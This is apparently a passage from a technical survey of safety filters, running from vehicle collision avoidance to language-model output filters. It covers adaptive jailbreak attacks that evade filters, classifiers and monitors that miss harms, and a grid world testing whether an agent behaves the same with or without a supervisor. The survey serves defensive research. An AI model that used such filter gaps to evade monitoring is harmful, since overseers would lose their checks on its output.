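The two sides can differ because V₁ and V₂ may depend on different policies. Suppose a vehicle 2 m wide can steer but not brake and is heading for the middle of a 1 m gap between two obstacles, each 3 m wide. It can move up to 1.5 m to either side before it reaches them. Let the margin be its sideways clearance as it passes.

If only the left obstacle existed, the vehicle could move 1.5 m to the right and pass it with 1 m to spare, so V₁ = 1. If only the right obstacle existed, the vehicle could do the same by moving left, so V₂ = 1. Each manoeuvre steers the vehicle into the other obstacle. With both present, the best the vehicle can do is aim for the middle and overlap each obstacle by half a metre, so V = −0.5.

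Two separate switching filters would let the vehicle continue straight ahead until it could move only half a metre to either side. Then both would intervene at once, one steering right and the other left. By then a collision would be unavoidable, because passing both obstacles on the outside would require moving 4.5 m sideways.

Control barrier functions have the same problem. Each one guarantees that some allowed action satisfies its own condition, but there may be no allowed action that satisfies two conditions at once. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft that would have to turn left to avoid one neighbour and right to avoid another. The paper avoids this by building the barrier functions around a shared evasive manoeuvre. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability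 and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) instead adds a planner that coordinates the vehicles, with a safety guarantee for three vehicles.

Jang and Xiao measured the effect without any learning error by computing the exact value function for each round obstacle and taking the minimum. This minimum correctly classified all safe states as safe, but it also classified some unsafe states as safe in every setting with more than one obstacle. In scenes where obstacles formed dead ends too tight for the car to turn round in, 1.3% of runs ended in a collision.

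The minimum is still useful as a warning, because a negative value proves that the state is unsafe. It can also be the starting point for computing the joint V, as Santos and colleagues start from the old value function. AnySafe trains with one picture at a time, so running it separately for two pictures would create the same gap. An engineer would have to combine the margins during training.

The language filter of Tabbara and colleagues does train on a joint margin, the distance to the nearest object that the sentence names. This is the right target, but the network may not learn it accurately. In the wiping task with exact object positions, the arm collided in 18% of runs with the separate filters and in 48% with the language filter, so the learning error outweighed any benefit of the joint margin. Tabbara and colleagues also saw the arm steer away from one forbidden object and hit another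 when the two stood close together.

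## Failure sets for language models and language-model agents

The filters described so far keep a machine away from physical states such as a collision or a spill. Researchers have also used such filters to stop language models from writing harmful text, and to stop agents built on those models from taking harmful actions. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so a text filter depends on labels from people or a classifier. For an agent, an engineer can sometimes label the outcome instead, such as a crash or an overspent budget.

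### Text generation as a dynamical system

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. But there are far too many possible texts to represent on a grid, and someone would still have to decide which ones are harmful.

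Most methods therefore use the model's *hidden states*, the vectors that each layer produces for each token. Each vector reflects the token and the text before it. As the model writes, these vectors trace a path through a latent space. A filter can check each vector and steer the model by adding a small vector to it, which changes the likely next tokens.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, point out that the exact state includes stored results for every earlier token and so grows with the text, but they keep only the latest vector from layer 20. Two texts with almost the same vector may continue differently, and the filter can't distinguish them, just as a robot's filter can't use information its encoder dropped. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely token. A system that picks at random among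 likely tokens can continue the same text in both safe and harmful ways.

The unsafe set is usually defined as the states from which even the best possible effort can't avoid failure. This definition isn't much help for text, because a model can always stop writing. If the text so far is harmless, stopping avoids every later failure, so the unsafe set is hardly larger than the failure set. Karnik and Bansal define the unsafe set this way, but they compute a value function that assumes nobody intervenes. A negative value then means that the model, left alone, will go on to write something harmful.

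### One label for a whole answer

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Their method is called SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A small network g turns the hidden state h into a feature vector z = g(h), and the state counts as safe if it satisfies every one of K inequalities:

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

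Each vector φₖ and number ξₖ define one side. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) explains that a loss similar to the hinge loss pushes each unsafe example across at least one side and keeps the safe examples within all of them. With two features and the sides z₁ ≤ 3 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4, the point (2, 1) is safe and (2, 3) is unsafe. If g left the hidden state unchanged, SaP would move (2, 3) to (1.5, 2.5), the nearest point of the safe region.

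The labels for SaP come from records of whether attacks on a model succeeded and from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of questions and answers. Crowdworkers checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violation. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Chen, As and Krause offer no formal guarantee for the polytope and list this among the method's limitations.

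In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace the flat sides with neural networks used as control barrier functions. Their method, BarrierSteer, also starts from one label per answer and copies it to the hidden state of every token. If a 60-token answer turns harmful at token 41, the hidden states of the first 40 tokens are also labelled unsafe. This is like labelling a whole run as failed because the vehicle hit the wall at the end. Some of those early labels may still be useful, because the hidden state can show that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. But they depend on what the model went on to write, and another continuation might have been harmless.

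When a hidden state falls outside the learned safe region, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change u that satisfies

∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

where b is the learned barrier function and α sets the strength of the correction. Tran and colleagues prove that this correction moves the state back towards the learned region, provided that a simple local approximation of the model's dynamics holds. With their default α of 0.01, the theorem only requires the violation to halve every 69 tokens, so a short answer could end before the state is back inside. They state that the guarantee also depends on the barrier capturing the intended meaning of safety, and that it covers hidden states, not the text itself.

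They trained the filter on nine known attack methods and tested it on the same nine with new harmful requests. They also tested it against an adaptive attack that searches for weaknesses in the protected model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Known attacks, no filter | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
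| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

For Gemma, the filter stopped every known attack but only about a quarter of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and that result varied widely between training runs. Like the Road Runner agent, an attacker who searches for gaps finds failures that a fixed test misses. Strengthening the correction on Qwen by raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut successful adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 29% to 77% and lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 56% to 38%.

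Tran and colleagues also trained 14 barriers, each on a different kind of harm, and combined them with a smooth version of the minimum:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( Σ e^(−κ bₖ(h)) )

The combined barrier B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so if B is non-negative, every bₖ is too. For barrier values of 0.5 and 0.2 and κ = 10, B is 0.195. The combined barrier reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for single barriers. This filter can push the hidden state in any direction and by any amount, so conflicts are less of a problem than for a vehicle, where separate filters can require incompatible manoeuvres.

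A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labeled each attack as a success or failure. Tran and colleagues say training labels can come from people or automated classifiers, and they cite this classifier for the latter. If it also supplies the training labels, any harm it fails to detect will be missing from both the learned failure set and the test results.

### A classifier that defines failure and scores the filter

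BRT-Align, the method of Karnik and Bansal, clearly has this problem. It uses the questions from BeaverTails with new answers from five open models, but not the crowdworkers' labels. Instead, a classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The margin is

l = 0.5 − c

so the text fails once c reaches 0.5. If c is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 after three successive tokens, the margins are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and without discounting the value is −0.2 from the first token onwards. One version of BRT-Align trains a network on the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = 0.99. A simpler version trains it to predict only the margin of the finished answer.

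The first version predicted the classifier's verdicts well. On Llama2-7B, it flagged 98% of the answers that the classifier would call offensive and passed 75% of the others. The average number of tokens before it flagged an offensive answer ranged from 7 to 12 across the five models. SaP flagged every offensive answer but passed fewer than 1% of the others.

BRT-Align steers the model by trying random changes to the hidden state whenever the value is too low and keeping the one with the highest value. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had led to offensive answers. Depending on the model, steering made 54% to 85% of the new answers inoffensive, compared with 12% to 40% for SaP. They chose the steering settings on the BeaverTails test set, partly by this same safety rate, so the results for that dataset are probably somewhat inflated.

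A larger problem is that the offensive-language classifier both defined failure and scored the results. Suppose that 100 of a model's answers are harmful and the classifier flags 20 of them. If steering makes 17 of those 20 inoffensive, the reported success rate is 85%, even though 83 of the 100 answers are still harmful.

The classifier appears to miss many harmful answers, judging by the paper's own figures. Karnik and Bansal used UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 harmful instructions written to get past a model's safety training. Before steering, the classifier rated between 96.0% and 99.6% of the five models' answers as safe. Some of these may have been refusals, but an accurate recipe for a poison would also pass if it contained no offensive language.

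On the BeaverTails test prompts, the classifier rated 86% to 98% of the answers as safe. In the first release of BeaverTails, crowdworkers labelled 57% of the answers unsafe. Those answers came from a different model, Alpaca-7B, so the gap doesn't show how many unsafe answers the classifier missed, but it is large enough that an engineer should have people check a sample of the answers rated safe.

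Steering towards a high score can also produce text that is inoffensive because it makes little sense. In one of the paper's examples, steering changes the output from a request that the reader imagine being a child who is the victim of a violent crime to a request that the reader imagine being a snowstorm.

Karnik and Bansal name the narrow classifier as their first limitation. They note that harmful text also includes misinformation and encouragement of self-harm, and that their method would work with any classifier. A broader classifier would improve the failure set, but finding what it misses would still require a separate source of labels.

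### A guaranteed distance from a classifier's threshold

An ordinary barrier function lets the system come arbitrarily close to failure. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, proposed a filter that keeps a fixed distance from it. They treat a token's passage through the model's layers as motion in continuous time, and steer the last token by changing the first. The clearance h is a threshold minus the toxicity score that a given classifier assigns to the last token. To keep h above a chosen margin ε, they use the penalty

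P(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. Whenever h is below a target h_c, the filter must raise it at a rate of at least β(P(h) − P(h_c)) / |P′(h)|, where β is a positive constant. In their simulation ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, so at h = 0.2 the clearance must grow by at least 0.115 per unit of time.

Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and h_c. The proof requires a smooth classifier, corrections of unlimited size that act continuously, and a suitable starting state. It applies only while the filter still affects the last token's score. They state that the result covers this idealised model and this score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model.

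If the real classifier isn't smooth, an engineer has to use a smooth approximation. If the two differ by at most η, the guaranteed margin shrinks from ε to ε − η. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, for example, a margin of 0.06 remains. An error in a robot's margin function carries over to its value function in the same way. The bound η doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes about which text is harmful.

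The simulation used only two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median smallest clearance was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the classifier's threshold, but 1.3% violated the margin that was supposed to be guaranteed. Singh and colleagues think this happened because the simulation updates the correction in steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

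### How far people agree on harmful text

Even a perfect copy of the human labels would contain the labelers' disagreements. In the larger release of BeaverTails, each question-answer pair received an average of 3.34 labels from different crowdworkers. Ji and colleagues report that the workers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time, and that 55% of the labels were "unsafe".

If this figure is the agreement between two workers who use "unsafe" equally often, they disagree on 18.3% of pairs. In half of these cases, or about 9.2% of all pairs, the first worker says "safe" and the second says "unsafe". A filter that copied the first worker perfectly would let through about one in six (9.2/55.4) of the answers that the second calls unsafe.

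What an engineer can do about this depends on why the workers disagree. Suppose every pair has a correct label and each worker independently gets 10% of them wrong. This would produce the observed disagreement, and a majority vote of three would reduce the errors to about 3%. But the same disagreement would arise if the workers agreed on 63% of the pairs and were evenly divided on the other 37%. In that case, the majority label for a disputed pair would depend on which workers were asked. Another three workers would reverse about half of the votes on the disputed pairs, or 18% of all labels.

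Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because both predict a split vote on 27% of pairs. More labels can distinguish them, because with ten per pair, occasional mistakes mostly produce votes of nine to one, while divided opinions produce many votes of five to five or six to four.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, which calls for better training. The written policy may be ambiguous, which calls for a clearer one. Or people may hold different values, which calls for a decision about whose views should count. A majority vote does not show which remedy is needed.

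To find the cause without asking people to explain every label, Oesterling and colleagues used 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and a text-embedding model that detects which of them a text mentions. For each annotator, they fit a simple rule that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present. These rules predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. When they applied the method to human ratings of conversations, they found that people had misread some instructions and that ratings differed systematically between demographic groups.

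People often misunderstand what to label. BeaverTails labels the question and answer together, so a harmful question with a polite refusal counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that many BeaverTails labels flip under policies that also take the question's intent into account. Pooling BeaverTails with a dataset that labels only questions would therefore train the filter on contradictory examples.

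People still disagree about what is unsafe when they have a written rule to follow. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, ten people judged each sampled text against the relevant rule. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's machine-made labels for 88.1% of the basic questions but 72.6% of the answers, which are what a text filter has to judge. Some mismatches may be errors in the machine's labels. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases.

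People agree even less about degrees of harm. When BeaverTails workers compared answers to the same question, they agreed on which was less harmful only 60.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A margin function must rank texts by how close they are to failure, so labels like these provide little training signal beyond its sign.

### Labels on outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for agents whose text leads to actions, and defines failure by the result of those actions. In the driving task, the margin is the car's distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Whether a car has hit an obstacle is much less a matter of opinion than whether a piece of text is harmful. In the shopping task, the margin is the user's budget minus the total price of the cart.

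In these tasks the unsafe set can be much larger than the failure set, because the agent can't always avoid failure by stopping. The shopping agent has a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains five items at $12 and five at $9. Removing the five $12 items leaves a total of $45. If the agent starts by removing two of the $9 items, the lowest total it can still reach is $51, so the purchase is certain to fail even though the agent has three removals left.

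The filter, ReGuard, is a small language model with one billion parameters. It reads a text description of the scene and learns the value of each possible answer from the discounted safety Bellman equation. Because it learns from many simulated runs, it can also propose a safe alternative when it blocks an action. Pandya and colleagues compared it with models trained on labels for single actions, letting each model choose every action itself. "Privileged" means a method had access to the car's true state.

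| How the driving model learned | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| From outcomes, with privileged state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| From single-action labels by the privileged policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| From outcomes, with text only (ReGuard) | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| From single-action labels by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| No driving training (GPT-5, minimal reasoning) | 39.5% | 59.4% |

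The gap between 77.3% and 44.4% came from the language model's weak judgement rather than from the use of single-action labels, because the same kind of label led to 81.9% when it came from a policy that had already learned the long-term consequences. The untrained models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, were also poor at predicting whether the car could still avoid a crash. Current models may judge better.

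They also trained a version of Llama Guard, a common filter for harmful text, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. As a filter on other driving models, it had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. When it handed control to a recovery policy instead, not many more runs reached the goal than with no filter. Its training labels marked only the failure set, so it usually flagged danger too late for any policy to recover.

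ReGuard often accepts actions from which its own recovery policy can't recover. Pandya and colleagues tested this by letting proposed actions go ahead and then having the recovery policy take over. ReGuard accepted 99% of the actions from which the policy could recover, but rejected only 56% of those from which it couldn't. It was much better at judging whether an ideal policy could still avoid failure. The labels were correct, so the problem lies in the recovery policy and in ReGuard's overestimate of it. An engineer who calibrated the filter only against the ideal policy would miss this problem.

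The shopping results are much less informative, because ReGuard and GPT-4o without any training for the task both stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts. In a third experiment, ReGuard advised another language model that played a human driver. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% when the simulated driver responded only to urgent warnings. However, ReGuard received the correct steering action from the privileged policy, so the experiment tested how well it persuaded the driver, not how well it judged danger.

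Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and that few tasks for AI agents have one. A simulator can add up a shopping cart, but it can't show whether a reader will follow dangerous instructions or how an insult will affect someone, so engineers can't replace text labels with outcome labels in such cases. An outcome formula can also omit a harm, so that if the agent meets the budget by removing the user's medicine from the cart, the margin is positive and the run counts as a success.

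### Rules learned from one-bit warnings

In some tasks, a person or a monitor can recognise a dangerous action but can't explain the rule behind it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language-model agent can work out the rule from warnings alone. In its method, EPO-Safe, the agent plans a series of actions, and after each action a monitor reports only whether it was dangerous. After several attempts, the agent compares the attempts that drew warnings with those that didn't and writes a list of rules for its next attempts, without any retraining of the model.

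Gallego used five small grid worlds in which the agent sees a reward but is judged by a hidden safety score, which may differ from the reward. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and pushing the box into a corner can't be undone. After one round, the agent had written a rule that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous but entering from the west was safe. An engineer can read and correct such a rule, as with a failure set written by hand.

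The median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five worlds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in four of them with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Agents that received only the reward often became less safe as they revised their rules. In a boat race where going round the wrong way is unsafe, one agent started in the right direction and then convinced itself to go the wrong way. All these results come from three runs per setting.

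Gallego tested imperfect monitors by adding false warnings to safe steps. When half of the safe steps triggered a false warning, the agent's safety score fell by 15% on average. The score didn't fall in two worlds, but it fell by 59% in one where the agent had to behave the same way whether or not a supervisor was present. In the boat race, the agent did badly when 5% of safe steps triggered a false warning but recovered when false warnings were more frequent. Gallego suggests that the agent finds a few false warnings convincing but becomes suspicious when there are many, though with so few runs the pattern could also be chance.

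Gallego did not test missed dangers but expects them to do more harm than false warnings. An agent can dismiss a false warning if the same action later passes without one, whereas a missed danger looks like a safe step. If the monitor missed each danger independently half of the time, an agent that took a dangerous action in all nine of its attempts would have only a 0.2% chance of never receiving a warning. But if the monitor can't detect that kind of danger, more attempts won't produce a warning, and the agent will have no reason to write a rule against it.
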